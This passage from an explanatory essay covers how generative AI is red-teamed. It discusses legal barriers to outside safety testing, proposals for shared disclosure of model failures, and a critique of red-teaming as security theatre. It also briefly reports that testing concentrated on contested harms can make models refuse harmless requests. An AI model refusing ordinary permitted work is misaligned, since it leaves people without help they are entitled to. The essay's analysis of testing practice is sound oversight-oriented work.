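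Researchers have made limited progress in gaining legal protection. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office rejected a proposed exemption that would have let them get around technical barriers to study bias and other harmful output in generative AI. It concluded that copyright law wasn't the main obstacle, since the researchers' problems came largely from companies' terms and control of accounts. Whether to allow testing is therefore still largely up to the developers, and The Next Web reported in 2026 that OpenAI's terms still prohibited unsolicited safety testing. The UK's defence for authorised testers covers particular kinds of illegal images and wouldn't protect someone who only wants to test for racist jokes.

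A failure in one model may also exist in others, but a researcher who finds one may currently have to contact each developer separately. In 2025 Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard report form, disclosure programmes that accept more than security faults, and a centre that would pass reports to every developer likely to be affected. Parts of such a system exist. Inie and colleagues mention a public database of AI failures run by the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance. Anthropic began a trial of responsible disclosure after red-teaming for national security risks. In a shared report on offensive content, the finder would also need to explain why the output is demeaning.

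### The charge of security theatre

Security theatre makes people feel safer without making them much safer. Feffer and colleagues argue that companies and governments come close to this when they present red-teaming as an answer to every possible risk of generative AI. The researchers think red-teaming can be valuable, but object to using a vague word to reassure regulators.

Feffer and colleagues examined six cases and found that specific examples of the harmful behaviour testers had found were published in only three. Developers often gave few details of their repairs, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the repairs had worked. No report gave the full cost, which made it hard to know whether an independent organisation could afford the same work. Feffer and colleagues also argue that a company's own staff may be reluctant to recommend stopping a release, while outsiders who might recommend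 it usually lack the power to make it happen.

Part of their criticism concerns testing for offensive content itself. They sorted 104 research papers by whether people would broadly agree that the output in question was harmful.

| Kind of risk | Examples | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| People disagree about the harm | Hate speech, violent pictures | 69 |
| People agree about the harm | Leaked private information, text for phishing | 19 |
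| Both | | 14 |
| Neither, at the outset | | 2 |

They think researchers have put too much effort into the first group, which takes attention away from the second and can make models refuse harmless requests. The warning about over-refusal is fair. But an output that people disagree about can still be harmful, and the disagreement may only mean that the people it demeans are outnumbered. The first group is also broader than offensive content, since it includes requests for bomb-making instructions. And a count of papers from 2024 is weak evidence of developers' priorities now. OpenAI's recent documents give outside testing for biology and cyberattacks much more prominence than testing for abuse, so too little testing for abuse may now be a greater danger than too much.

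Developers concede some of this criticism in their publications. OpenAI's staff accept that findings go out of date, and Microsoft's testers don't expect their work ever to be finished. They defend organised testing mostly on practical grounds, because testers find faults that a developer can repair before release, as OpenAI did with DALL-E. Feffer and colleagues add support for this defence, since red-teaming in all six of their cases exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They also cite a survey in which 98% of respondents agreed that leading AI laboratories should commission outside testers before deploying powerful models, although agreeing with the principle doesn't commit a laboratory to doing so.

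None of this answers the complaint about reassurance, which depends on what a company tells the public and how it would respond to a bad result. A developer can answer it by publishing what it did and didn't test, how many attempts it made, what it fixed and what result would have delayed the release.

Official risk assessments can fail in the same way. EU law requires X to identify and reduce the risks its service creates, but Vergnolle found that X had produced three annual reports without assessing Grok as a risk. One classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She wants the European Commission to establish that platforms can't leave services built into their own products out of their risk assessments.
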